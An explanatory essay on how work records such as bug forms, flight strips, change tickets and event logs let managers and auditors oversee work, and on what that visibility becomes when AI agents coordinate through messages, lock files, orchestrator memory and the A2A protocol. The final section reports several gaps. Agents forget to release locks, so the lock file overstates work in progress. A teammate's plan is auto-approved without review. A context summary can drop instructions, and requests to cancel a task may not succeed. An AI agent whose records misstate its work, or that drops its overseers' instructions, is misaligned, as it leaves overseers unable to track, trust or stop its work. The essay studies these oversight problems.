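# What Overseers Stop Seeing When AI Agents Replace Tickets, Queues and Status Boards

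## How tickets, queues and status boards coordinate work

Tickets, queues and status boards are records that people keep in order to share work. A ticket describes one piece of work, such as a fault to repair or a request to answer, and usually names the person responsible and the stage the work has reached. A queue is a list of tickets waiting for someone to take them. A status board sorts many tickets by stage, on a wall or a screen, so that anyone can see which jobs are waiting, under way or finished. Most of what researchers know about such records comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the field that studies how people work together and how computers can help.

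Managers and auditors also read these records because they are responsible for oversight, which means checking work that others do and stepping in when it goes wrong. The sociologist Strauss (1988) observed in *The Articulation of Project Work* that people who delegate a task almost always leave some discretion to whoever takes it on. Some other person or body keeps the authority to monitor the work, assess it and, if necessary, correct it.

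An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent assigned to fix a bug may search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the failures and edit again before it reports back. Several agents can split a large job. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites four forms of oversight for software development with such systems: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Monitoring and review both require a record to read, which for human work has very often been the ticket.

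### Why shared work needs articulation

When tasks depend on one another, a team can do each one well and still fail because they do not fit together. Someone has to divide the work, decide who does what and in which order, and adjust the plan when a part arrives late or wrong. CSCW researchers call this articulation work, which Strauss defined as the specifics of putting together tasks, sequences of tasks and larger units "in the service of work flow". In one of his examples, a mountain expedition, keeping accidents down depends on surveying the terrain and climate, getting equipment that may include specially made gloves, recruiting people who are good at climbing ice or reading regional weather, and rearranging all of this when conditions change.

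Much of this effort goes unnoticed. Some people are officially responsible for coordination, but Strauss pointed out that secretaries on research projects do a great deal of it without the title. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, describe such coordination as work done in real time to get things back on track, and find it in the jobs of head nurses, parents and air traffic controllers. In their smallest example, a host forgets to order a projector for a talk, and somebody has to work out whether there is time to print a handout.

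Lindley and colleagues argue that agents change who does the articulation work but do not remove the need for it. They imagine a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data-gathering, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The statistician still has to know which hypothesis the code was meant to test, and whether it has changed since. The argument rests mainly on earlier CSCW theory, with three small qualitative cases as illustration. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) cites a study by Boulus-Rødje and colleagues that is consistent with this. Academics who worked repeatedly with generative AI were continually breaking up tasks, monitoring outputs and adjusting their methods to the system's limitations.

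In that study, people did the articulation work, but agents can do some of it too. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of scientific work with agents, counts an agent's own planning, its choice of tools and its division of a workflow into parts as articulation work. A manager who wants to follow how a job was organised then has to look inside the software.

### A procedure and an artifact

Two people at neighbouring desks can do their articulation work by talking. Talking takes more time and effort as the number of people and dependencies grows, and at some point most groups start writing things down in a fixed form. The standard account of these written systems is *Coordination mechanisms* (Schmidt and Simone, 1996), which defines a coordination mechanism as a protocol together with an artifact. The protocol is a set of procedures and conventions that prescribe how people fit their interdependent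 activities together. The artifact is a lasting symbolic object, such as a form or a card, that embodies the protocol.

Coordinating work takes both a form and an agreement about how to use it. Blank forms don't coordinate anything until people agree who fills them in and where they go next, and without a form, everyone has to remember what was agreed.

The definition took some years to settle. *Social Mechanisms of Interaction* (1994), a COMIC Project report edited by Schmidt, used the older name "mechanism of interaction". COMIC, a European research project, had first defined the mechanism as a device that itself directs and carries the coordination. Its researchers found hardly anything in real workplaces that fit this definition, because people had to move, read and update paper at every step. They therefore redefined the mechanism as a protocol supported by an artifact, and left open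 how much of the protocol people carry out and how much a machine does. In a computational version, one worker's change reaches the others automatically.

Changing a record does not itself change the work it describes. For example, ticking "corrected" on a form does not correct the problem. This separation lets people plan and argue on paper before they commit themselves. It also means that a record can be wrong, which matters to anyone outside the work who reads it.

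### The bug form at Foss Electric

Schmidt and Simone's most detailed case comes from Foss Electric, a Danish manufacturer that was developing a measuring instrument called the S4000. Carstensen, Sørensen and Tuikka (1995), in *Let's Talk About Bugs!*, studied the testing of the instrument's software, which had more than 200,000 lines of code. The testers came from several departments, including quality assurance, marketing and service, and had different concerns, such as ease of use or stability. Two testers could describe the same fault in different words, and one symptom could have several causes. When the designers found that they could no longer coordinate or monitor the testing, they invented a form to help them do so.

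Carstensen's chapter in the COMIC report describes the form closely. It was a single sheet with print on both sides, and the rule was one original for each bug. Five roles handled it:

- The testers found the bugs.
- A "spec-team" of three designers diagnosed them. One knew the user interface, one the measuring algorithms, and one the software that connected to the hardware and the network.
- The software designers made the corrections. Every module of the program had one designer responsible for it.
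- The central file manager, one of the designers, kept a ring binder of all the forms the spec-team had dealt with.
- The platform master, a post the designers took in turn, ran the integration period, a week that followed every three to six weeks of development and in which the team put the software together and checked it.

The form travelled between them in seven steps.

1. A tester wrote down the instrument and software version, what he had done and how the instrument had reacted, marked the bug as catastrophic, essential or cosmetic, and sent the form to the spec-team.
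2. The spec-team, which usually met once a week, weeded out duplicates and decided whether to accept, postpone or reject each bug. For an accepted bug it checked the tester's classification, wrote a diagnosis, named the modules and the responsible designer, estimated the time needed and chose the development period for the repair. The original then went to the designer.
3. The spec-team sent the rejected forms, and copies of the accepted ones, to the central file manager.
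4. The designer corrected the bug, noted the date, the time spent, the changes made and the files affected, and sent the form to the central file manager.
5. Two days before the integration period, the central file manager passed the pile of corrected forms to the platform master.
6. The platform master sent any form whose correction failed the check back to the spec-team, and the cycle began again.
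7. Forms whose corrections passed went back to the central file manager for good.

Each entry gave the next person information they would otherwise have had to ask for. The spec-team could start a diagnosis from the tester's account of what he had done, without finding him first. The modules field determined who would do the repair, because each module already had a designer. The estimate and development period let the designer schedule the repair around his other work, and his list of modified files showed the platform master where to start checking.

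The form was also a request that the recipient could refuse. A designer who thought the estimate was too low or the diagnosis was wrong returned the form with a note, and the two sides negotiated. Carstensen's diagram of the procedure has separate arrows for these refusals, so disagreement was part of the protocol.

### The binder as a picture of the whole system

Whoever held the original had to act on it. That convention alone would have moved a bug from tester to repair without a central record, but each person would have known only about the forms on his own desk. The binder, kept in the room where the designers worked, let people find out about the others. It had seven sections, each in chronological order.

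| Section of the binder | What it held | Who had to act next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not corrected, category 1 (catastrophic) | Copies | The responsible designer |
| 2. Not corrected, category 2 (essential) | Copies | The responsible designer |
| 3. Not corrected, category 3 (cosmetic) | Copies | The responsible designer |
| 4. Postponed | Originals | Nobody for the time being |
| 5. Rejected | Originals | Nobody |
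| 6. Corrected, not yet verified | Copies | The central file manager, then the platform master |
| 7. Corrected and verified | Originals | Nobody |

Because of the rule about possession, a copy in the binder meant that the original was with someone who owed the project a piece of work. If the original was in the binder, nobody owed any work on it.

Nobody could judge the condition of 200,000 lines of code by reading them. But Sections 1 to 3 of the binder listed every fault that the spec-team had accepted and no designer had yet fixed, sorted by severity, with a name and an estimate on each sheet. A thick first section a month before release was bad news for the whole instrument, whichever modules the bugs were in. If the sixth section was thick, the designers were keeping up but the checking still had to be done. Carstensen reports that managers used the binder to get an overview of progress.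 He lists this among the purposes of the form, along with giving designers and testers an overview of their own, so the visibility was at least partly intended.

The record was incomplete. A tester who knew which designer was responsible might go straight to him, and if someone fixed a bug on the spot, the task never appeared in the work plans. Testers in other departments could not easily get to the binder. When a copy left section 6 and no verified original replaced it, the correction had presumably failed, and the central file manager could check that the bug had reappeared among the uncorrected ones. The procedure did not require this check, and whether it happened depended on who held the post. Still, most cases followed the procedure, because the people who updated the record needed it themselves. A designer who kept a finished form in his drawer kept his correction out of the pile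 that the platform master would verify.

### Cards that coordinate without an overview

Besides the bug form, Schmidt and Simone describe a kanban system in a factory. Kanban is Japanese for "card" or "sign". A card travels with each container of parts. When a worker further down the line has used up the parts, the card goes back to the worker who makes them, as an order to produce another batch. Nobody makes parts without a card, so the number of cards in circulation and the quantity of parts per card limit how much stock can pile up.

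Of all the artifacts the COMIC researchers examined, the kanban card came closest to coordinating work by itself, although a person still had to take each card, read it and send it to the right work station. A worker can learn from the card what to make and how much, without a meeting or a plan of the factory.

The operator learns almost nothing else from the card. News of demand travels up the line one station at a time, and only as fast as the stations below use up their parts. Schmidt and Simone found that the cards gave operators no overview of production and no way to anticipate disturbances. This was a problem when demand swung sharply, because the number of cards suited only modest variation. Workers then interfered with the system, for instance by keeping a card in a pocket to delay the order. To know when to do this, they had to learn about the state of production in some other way.

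The workers inside the system lacked the overview, and a manager reading the same cards would have lacked it too. Each card was legible, and a supervisor could walk the floor and count containers, but nobody could see all the cards in one place. (The "kanban boards" that software teams use today borrow the name but put all the cards on one display.) So people can coordinate a complicated process, day after day, through a lasting artifact and a strict protocol, even when nobody can see the whole process. Coordination needs the right information to reach the next worker, but for an overview somebody has to collect that information in one place and keep it current. At Foss Electric, that took photocopies, a binder and a designer whose job was to maintain it.

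Foss Electric's designers accepted that effort because they needed the overview for their own work, and their managers could then read the binder with little extra effort. AI agents may not need such an overview. A program can pass each result directly to the agent that needs it and count unfinished tasks in its own memory, where no manager looks. That would be the kind of computational mechanism the COMIC researchers had in mind, in which changes reach other workers automatically, and it could coordinate the work very well. But managers and auditors had come to rely on the old records for their own purposes, such as finding a task's owner or stopping the task. What can they still see of the work when the workers no longer need those records?

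## What managers and auditors could see because workers kept these records

Work records let managers and auditors perform seven oversight functions: seeing outstanding work, finding its owner, confirming that someone had authorised it, relying on a second person's check, learning the reasons for a decision, finding patterns over time, and stopping or reordering the work.

Some oversight functions took almost no effort from the overseer, because workers already kept the records for their own coordination. This is incidental visibility. Organisations added other functions deliberately, for instance by putting an approval field on a form because auditors would ask for it. The origin of a function affects how easily an organisation can lose it. Workers who no longer need a record will probably stop keeping it, and overseers will then lose whatever they happened to see in it, but an approval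 field stays until somebody removes or bypasses it.

### Outstanding work and its owner

Air traffic controllers long worked with a radar screen, which showed where each aircraft was, and a board of paper flight strips beside it. Each flight in the sector had a strip showing its planned route, its altitude and what the controllers had decided so far. A printer produced the strip a few minutes before the aircraft was due. The controller put it in a holder on the board, moved it as the traffic changed, and wrote on it when the pilot agreed to something new. For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay followed one team at a control centre near Paris for four months, took timed notes on more than 100 hours of work, and visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands for comparison.

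Air traffic controllers could judge at a glance how much work was outstanding from the number of flight strips and the amount of writing on them. In Bordeaux, where the strips were yellow, they talked of the board "getting yellow". When a storm forced them to reroute every aircraft, anyone in the room could recognise the resulting pattern of annotations. The overview was good enough for a change of shift. A relief controller looked over the strips and the radar, sometimes asked a question or two, and usually started directing traffic within a minute. The previous controller stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble.

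None of this was a report to management. The French teams had no official supervisor, and senior controllers took turns running the room. Controllers in the United States gave similar reasons for writing on strips. For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues had experts record the markings at five control centres for about 220 hours, and controllers said that the common and important ones helped them remember and communicate. The overview this gave overseers was therefore incidental, and only those who looked at the strips got it. Mackay's host at the Amsterdam approach centre said that controllers "never write on strips anymore", but four out of five of the roughly 50 used strips the host handed over had writing on them.

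The strips also showed who was responsible for each aircraft. When traffic grew and a sector had to be split between two positions, a controller carried the strips across, and everyone understood that whoever picked up a strip was now responsible for that aircraft. In airport towers, controllers passed or threw strips from one position to the next. Mackay heard of two that went astray. A busy student put one in his pocket, and another fell on the floor without the receiving controller noticing at first. The aircraft still appeared on radar in such cases, so controllers had a second source that did not depend on anyone handling the paper correctly.

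Software teams had a similar arrangement on a screen. In *Workflow Systems*, Grinter (2000) studied two companies that used a configuration management tool, which stores every version of each component of a product and controls who may change it. "Tool Corp." made the tool and used it for its own development, with 14 to 18 developers and about a million lines of code. "Computer Corp." had around 700 development staff and was just adopting it. The tool's main view listed each component with its latest version, state and current owner. A component was "checked out" while somebody was changing it and "checked in" once the change was finished.

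Developers looked at this view before they started work, because two people who changed the same file at once would have to merge their versions. One developer saw that a colleague had checked out the module he wanted, and emailed to ask whether the colleague could include a small change. A separate part of the tool listed faults and requests, each with a priority, a state and an assigned developer, and emailed each developer their assigned problems every day. As with the S4000 binder, a manager could see what was unfinished, and who it was assigned to, from a list that the developers already relied on.

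Grinter also found that some teams at Computer Corp. still put the product together by hand. One developer, the build manager, visited every colleague to collect the latest changes, sometimes two or three times a day near a release. The visits were tedious, but through them build managers learned much more than their colleagues knew about the state of the whole product. The tool collected the changes automatically, and every build manager who had tried both ways preferred it. Teams that used it no longer needed the visits, and presumably lost some of the knowledge that came from them.

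### A second check at the hand-off

A hand-off, when one person passes a task to another, is a natural moment for catching mistakes because the person who receives the task has to understand it before going on.

Two or three controllers usually shared a position near Paris. The radar controller spoke to the pilots, and the planning controller dealt with incoming flights and neighbouring sectors. The two sometimes wrote on different strips on the same board at the same time, and Mackay observed that each noticed the other's annotation and checked it at the next opportunity. When planning controllers were on the telephone, they also spoke for the benefit of the colleague beside them.

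Sociologists had studied this kind of work before Mackay, among them Harper and Hughes (1992) in *What a f-ing system*. The University of St Andrews' *Artifact as an Audit Trail* summarises fieldwork by Hughes and colleagues in which each team member wrote on the strips in a different colour and crossed out old values without erasing them. Colleagues, and investigators after an incident, could therefore see what had changed and who had changed it, and could work out how a flight had reached its present situation.

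Most of this checking happened because two people with overlapping jobs worked from the same paper strips, not because a rule required it. Mackay found that the official guidelines for designing new systems left out such informal practices. Some prototype electronic systems separated controllers' roles more, which made responsibility clearer but reduced the overlap that had let one controller notice another's mistake. Controllers at Maastricht almost completely ignored their new on-screen strips because the strips arranged themselves automatically. In two days, the only person Mackay saw using them was a student taking his qualification test.

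Mackay's study shows clearly how the checking worked but gives little evidence of how much it mattered. It doesn't count the errors that one controller caught for another, and Mackay acknowledges that such benefits are difficult to quantify. Digital strips have since replaced paper ones in lower-airspace control centres in Europe (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020, *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*). But anyone who designs a replacement has to know that controllers check each other's work, and a list of the information printed on a strip would not reveal this.

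### The reasons for a change

At Tool Corp., an overseer who came across a strange decision months later could find part of the reason for it in the configuration management tool. Grinter's *Using a Configuration Management Tool to Coordinate Software Development* reports that the tool required developers to link each new version of a component to a logged problem or request before saving it. Developers could also explain the change in a free comment field. After two years, the links and comments had become a history of the product.

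Developers used this history to coordinate with people who had worked on the code before them, some of whom had left. When the company decided to change a name that appeared throughout the product, the developers looked up the entry for an earlier name change and followed its links to the files that had needed editing. This gave them nearly all the places to look, except in modules newer than the earlier change. They also checked the old comments for difficulties. Another developer, who maintained interface code that somebody else had written, read the comments before choosing how to solve a problem.

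The link was more reliable than the comment because the tool would not accept a change without a link. Developers wrote shorter comments when deadlines were tight, and colleagues who read them later found them almost meaningless. An auditor who relied on this history could nearly always find out which request a change belonged to, but might find no explanation of why the developer had solved it that way if the team had been busy that week.

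The tool's makers designed the link to keep development under control, and the developers wrote comments for other developers. Outside readers could see the reasons as a by-product of this work.

### A point where someone can stop or reorder the work

Because the rule about links required a logged problem for every change, whoever created and assigned the problems also decided what work could start. At Tool Corp., a small group met every couple of days to create and assign them. Developers who finished their assignments before the next meeting could not change any code, and at times the group could not meet often enough to keep them in work.

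The managers dealt with this by giving developers the supervisor role in the tool's problem-reporting part, which let them create problems and assign them to themselves. Many developers liked it. They broke large problems into smaller ones, estimated how long each would take and planned their days with the list. The managers were glad not to have to read and assign every minor item.

In exchange, the company gave up a decision point, because nobody else decided whether work should begin on the problems that developers created themselves. Every change still had a linked problem with an owner and a priority, so the records looked as complete as before. A manager who read only the list of problems and owners, without checking who had created each problem, could easily have missed the lost decision point.

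Reordering worked differently in the control room, where the board determined what people attended to next. A planning controller kept a strip in her own area if it could wait, moved it to the edge of the radar controller's view if he would need it soon, and put it on top of his strips if it was urgent. Controllers also pushed a strip sideways in its holder to mark a conflict or set a reminder, which took less than a second's thought. Controllers arranged these records for their own use, but rearranging them could change the work.

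An overseer needs that connection, because moving a ticket to the top of a queue does nothing if workers take their next job from somewhere else. The tool at Tool Corp. displayed priorities but let developers choose their own order, so a manager could raise a task's priority but would still have had to speak to somebody to be sure it would be done first. The tool did not reliably stop work either. A few developers occasionally edited files they had already checked in, even though their colleagues assumed that nobody would change those files any more.

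### How auditors test authorisation

Organisations have designed authorisation into these records more often than any other function. When a pilot and a controller near Paris agreed on a new altitude, the controller underlined it on the flight strip, and that mark was the legal record of their agreement. The Dutch control centres, which were more hierarchical than the French ones, reserved a space on the strip for a supervisor's signature.

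A mark that moves work along can also prove later that somebody approved it. The University of St Andrews' *Artefact as an Audit Trail* summarises a study of invoices at a small catering company. The 17 people in the office passed invoices from tray to tray and stamped, coded, initialled or signed them, and some invoices needed the chairman's approval. The marks showed the next clerk what remained to be done, and once the firm had dealt with an invoice, they were evidence that the staff had done the work properly.

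The equivalent in an IT department is the change ticket, a record of a proposed change to a live computer system. It usually names who requested, made and approved the change. Developers use change tickets to schedule releases and avoid conflicts between them, but companies often include the approval step mainly because auditors will test it.

Financial auditors care about such tickets because a company's accounts come out of its computer systems. If a programmer can quietly alter the software that calculates invoices, every invoice is in doubt. External auditors cannot trace each transaction back to its origin. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) explains that auditors examine the company's controls, which are measures to reduce particular risks. They first check whether a control would work as designed, then whether it worked in practice. For example, they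 may test whether an employee can enter an invoice and have it paid without a purchase order approved by someone else.

The phrase "someone else" refers to separation of duties, the rule that the party who makes a change may not be the one who approves it. It turns the informal second check of the control room into a requirement. For change tickets, a typical test of authorisation and separation of duties goes like this:

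1. The auditor obtains a list of all the changes to the live system during the year. The list should come from the system itself, because a change that somebody made without a ticket will not be in the ticket queue.
2. The auditor picks a sample of changes from the list and asks for the ticket that belongs to each.
3. For each ticket, the auditor checks that a person with the authority to approve the change did so, and that the approval came before the release.
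4. The auditor compares the names of the people who wrote, approved and released the change. Access rights matter here too, since a programmer who is able to approve his own changes may do so next month even if he has not done so yet.
5. If a ticket fails, the auditor finds out why and decides whether the control is still reliable enough to depend on.

*The Benefits of Process Mining in Auditing* (Davelaar, 2014), a talk by an IT auditor at the accounting firm KPMG, gives a sample of 25 cases as the usual alternative to examining the whole year. If a share *p* of all changes lacked proper approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)^25. The auditor will therefore miss the problem about 7 per cent of the time when one change in ten is faulty, and about 78 per cent of the time when one in a hundred is. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether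 a company generally follows its approval rule, but it is unlikely to catch a single change that an employee wanted to hide.

### Patterns over time, and process mining

Each time someone opens, edits, approves or closes a ticket in a computer system, the system can record the step, the person and the time in an event log. Process mining uses these logs to reconstruct how work actually flowed.

*Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, gives an example of what the event log adds to the document. An invoice for internet services has a posting date of 10 February, a value of $120 and John's signature. The log shows that Mike entered the invoice on 12 February at 8:23 with a value of $100, and that John changed the value to $120 at 8:43 and signed a minute later. An auditor who had only the invoice could not have discovered the later entry date or the changed amount.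 The paper stresses that the system records these events automatically, without the cooperation of the person under audit. It sets aside the case in which that person can alter the log, since no form of auditing would be safe then.

Suppose a company requires one person to write a change, a different person to approve it, and somebody then to release it to the live system. On one day the log contains five rows:

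| Case | Step | Person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Write | Amira | 09:10 |
| 101 | Approve | Amira | 11:30 |
| 102 | Write | Ben | 13:15 |
| 102 | Release | Chloe | 13:40 |
| 101 | Release | Chloe | 14:00 |

An analyst would proceed as follows.

1. Choose what counts as a case and which steps to include. A case here is one change. If the analyst had chosen the whole day's release as the case, all five rows would belong together and the result would look quite different.
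2. Group the rows by case and put them in order of time. Case 101 becomes write, approve, release. Case 102 becomes write, release.
3. Count how many cases follow each sequence. There are two sequences here with one case each. A real log may have thousands of cases, and the rare sequences are often the ones worth reading.
4. Draw a map with a box for each step and an arrow wherever one step directly follows another. This log gives three arrows: from write to approve, from approve to release, and from write straight to release.
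5. Compare the sequences with the rule. Case 102 skipped approval.
6. Compare the people. Case 101 has the right steps in the right order, but Amira approved her own change, which violates separation of duties.
7. Calculate the times. Case 101 waited 2 hours 20 minutes for approval and another 2 hours 30 minutes for release. Case 102 was finished in 25 minutes.

Software can do steps 2 to 7 for every case of the year, so the auditor no longer has to rely on a sample of 25 that may not include case 102. The first step is still laborious. Jans and colleagues warn that the data may be spread over many tables in a company's system, and that turning it into a usable log took considerable manual effort. Someone also has to interpret the result. Ben may have made an emergency repair with his manager's permission by telephone, and no analysis of these five rows could show that.

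In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied process mining to procurement data from a leading global bank, whose internal auditors had already examined the data with conventional procedures. They found numerous transactions that they considered relevant to an audit and that the auditors had not detected, including payments without approval, violations of separation of duties and breaches of the bank's own procedures.

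Both examinations used the same data, so the difference must come from the methods and the people who applied them, which makes the study fairly persuasive. However, it covers one process at one bank, and the researchers themselves judged which transactions mattered. A payment with no approval in the log is a good reason to ask questions, but somebody may have approved it on paper. In later work, *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans also looked for employees who appeared in several potential violations, a pattern that an auditor with a small sample would hardly ever notice. Handler and Preslmayr (2023) report in *Case Study* that they have used process mining in their public audits at the City of Vienna since 2016.

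Managers can use the same technique to look for inefficiency. The Business Process Intelligence Challenge, an annual contest, gives researchers and consultants a real event log and some questions from the manager responsible for the process. In 2013 the data came from the Belgian branch of Volvo IT, which ran a ticket system for computer faults. van Dongen, Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*, describe three logs:

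| Log | Cases | Events | Events per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents (restoring service to a customer) | 7,554 | 65,533 | 8.7 |
| Closed problems (finding and removing the cause) | 1,487 | 6,660 | 4.5 |
| Open problems | 819 | 2,351 | 2.9 |

Volvo IT's support staff worked in three lines. The first line, which included the service desk, passed incidents it could not solve to the second, and some went on to the third. The manager asked whether staff passed incidents to the second and third lines too often or too early, and how often tickets bounced between teams. The manager also asked whether staff misused the status "wait user", which means that the ticket is waiting for the customer, to hide long resolution times, and where the two IT organisations that handled the tickets differed.

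Nobody could have answered these questions from a single ticket. Twelve teams sent in analyses. One team found that some incidents had gone straight from the first line to the third, which the manager had not asked about. Another found that incidents with more handovers took longer to resolve, and identified the support teams and products where incidents bounced around a lot and "wait user" seemed to be misused. Several entrants were consultants or academics in other countries, who worked from the logs and the manager's questions.

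Outsiders can misread a log for the same reason. If incidents with more handovers take longer, the handovers may be slowing them down, or difficult incidents may need more teams and more time. One juror praised an entry for its caution about individual employees and asked of such results, "Is this team slow or just deals with the more complicated cases?" Similarly, the log shows how long a ticket had the "wait user" status, but an analyst would have to ask the customer whether anyone was really waiting for an answer.

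Staff at Volvo IT changed a ticket's status to get a fault repaired, and in some cases the analysis came years later. The log published as *BPI Challenge 2013, open problems* (Steeman, 2013) runs from November 2006 to June 2012. Patterns of this kind were mostly incidental. Analysts could find them because many people had recorded their steps in the same system, with the same categories, for a long time.

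### What each function depended on

The record was of little use for following current work when workers did not need it to be accurate themselves. In one print shop, for example, staff entered some jobs in the workflow system only after finishing them. Functions designed for oversight relied on other things, such as a rule the software enforced or a log that the person being audited could not change.

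| Oversight function | What in the artifact supplied it | Incidental or designed in | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| See outstanding work | Strips on the board; the list of unsolved problems | Mostly incidental | Workers keeping the record current because they worked from it, and an overseer who looked |
| Find the owner | Possession of a strip; the owner's name beside a component or problem | Incidental for the overseer, designed for colleagues | One recognised owner at a time, and an update at every hand-off |
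| Confirm authorisation | Underlined altitudes; signatures; the approval field on a change ticket | Usually designed in | An approver with real authority, a date before the release, and a complete list of changes to test against |
| Rely on a second check | A shared board and coloured annotations; separate names for author and approver | Incidental in the control room, designed in for change tickets | Two different people, both of whom understood the work and looked at it |
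| Learn the reasons | The link from a change to a problem; the comment field | Incidental for the overseer, though the tool enforced the link | Time to write a useful comment |
| Find patterns over time | Case, step, person and time in the event log | Mostly incidental | Consistent categories over a long period, and someone who knew the work well enough to interpret the results |
| Stop or reorder work | The position of a strip; the assignment of problems before work could start | Incidental in the control room, designed in at Tool Corp. | Workers taking their next task from the record, with no easy way round it |

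## How AI agents coordinate, and where the shared record goes

What an overseer can no longer see when agents take over depends on where the agents keep the information that people used to put in tickets. Suppose, for example, an online shop's payment service has begun to charge some customers twice.

### A payment fault handled with tickets

1. Reported. At 09:05 a customer-service worker opens a ticket with two order numbers and marks it urgent. The manager of the payments team sees it in the queue, among the team's other outstanding work, and moves it to the top.
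2. Diagnosed. Nadia, a developer, puts her name on the ticket, so everyone knows who the owner is. By 11:30 she has found that the service repeats a payment request when the bank is slow to answer, and that the bank treats the repeat as a new payment. She writes the reason in the ticket in two sentences.
3. Fixed. Nadia changes the code so that both requests carry the same reference number, which lets the bank recognise the repeat. She submits a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody has to review before it becomes part of the product, and links it to the ticket.
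4. Reviewed. Owen, who has worked on refunds, provides the second check. He asks what happens if the customer cancels between the two requests. Nadia adds a test for this case, and he approves the change.
5. Released. Ruth, the release manager, authorises the change at 15:00, and a colleague releases it half an hour later. Until then she could have stopped it.

The closed ticket, with its names and times, then joins several years of earlier tickets that an analyst can search for patterns. The company has performed all seven oversight functions, and apart from Ruth's approval, hardly anyone did anything solely for oversight.

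### Messages and a shared task list

Agents can divide a job by writing to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature for this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One session acts as the lead, which splits the work into tasks and starts teammates. These are separate sessions with their own context windows (the text a model can take into account at one time). Teammates receive instructions from the lead but not its earlier conversation.

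Each agent has a mailbox, a file on the user's computer where the program puts messages from the other agents. The agents usually also share a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and an agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The program locks a file during a claim so that two agents cannot take the same task.

This is very close to a small ticket queue. The user who started the team can display the task list, read any teammate's transcript, and send a teammate new instructions or stop it. She also receives requests for permission to run commands, which teammates cannot approve for her. But a manager at another computer sees none of this, because Claude Code keeps the list on the user's computer and never uploads it.

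The list can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks any tasks that depend on it. Somebody is at least likely to notice this error, because it holds up the work.

When a teammate agent in planning mode sends its plan to the lead agent for approval, Claude Code approves it immediately, without the lead reviewing it. Someone who later found the request and the approval could easily think the lead had checked the plan.

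### Lock files

Agents can also coordinate with much less than a task list. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

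An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, or lock file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", in a folder called "current_tasks". The agents shared their code through git, a version-control system, and if two of them claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the lock file. A new session then started in a clean environment, and the agent looked for another task. The agents did not send each other messages, and they had no orchestrator, meaning a program or agent that assigns tasks to other agents and tracks their runs.

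At any moment, the folder showed which tasks were under way. In a simplified version of the procedure from UT Austin lecture slides, each agent writes its name in the file, which would also show who owns the task. Deleted locks remain in git's history, so a reader can still trace the order in which the agents claimed tasks.

The folder did not show what remained to be done or in which order. Carlini let the agents choose, and they mostly took the "next most obvious" problem. He used the tests to steer them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks and stricter enforcement to prevent this. The checks could stop bad work, but he could not have changed the agents' priorities by moving a lock file.

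Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had less success with locks. Its agents used a shared file to check what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their status. They held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A forgotten lock looks the same as a lock on work in progress, so an overseer who relied on that file would have overestimated how much work was under way.

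Cursor gave up the arrangement. In the later design, which Willison summarises in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. In the payment example, the judge's decision would close the ticket.

### An orchestrator's internal state

When an orchestrator is in charge, it keeps track of what each agent is doing, so the agents don't need a shared file. If the orchestrator is a language model, much of that information is in its context window. When a long conversation no longer fits, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* warns that every such summary loses something, possibly including instructions of the form "don't do X". For example, if the shop's finance department had asked that nobody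 refund a customer until it had checked the amounts, the summary might omit that request. A ticket would keep the request until somebody edited it.

The orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a script that starts other agents in parallel or in stages, stores their results in variables and determines what happens next. The model that wrote the script gets back only the final answer. Anthropic presents this as a way to move the plan into code that people can read and run again.

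The script specifies exactly how the program will divide the work, and few human teams could explain their own division of work so precisely. But the script doesn't record what happens in a particular run. At some point the program may have checked 31 of 50 suspicious payments and sent four back for a second opinion. The computer's memory holds these figures, accurate and current, but they disappear when the program ends unless something displays or saves them.

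### Standard task states between organisations

The bank in the example has its own agents, and the shop cannot look into their files or memory. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a standard for handing work across such boundaries. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

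A task in A2A has one of nine states. It can be submitted, working, waiting for further input or waiting for authentication. Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final states, and the ninth, unspecified, covers tasks whose condition is unknown. If the shop's agent asks the bank's agent to look for duplicate charges, the shop can request the task's current state at any time or subscribe to updates. Several people or dashboards can follow the same task and receive the same events in the same order. The Agentic AI Foundation calls such exchanges structured and observable, which is fair for a single hand-off. It also points out that agents can delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", so the work can continue without anyone looking at the exchange.

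The record holds less information than a good ticket. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a task has an identifier, a second identifier that groups related tasks, a status, results, a message history and a free-form field for other data. There is no standard field for a responsible person, an approver or a priority. The agent that does the work decides which messages to keep in the history. The client can ask the agent to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

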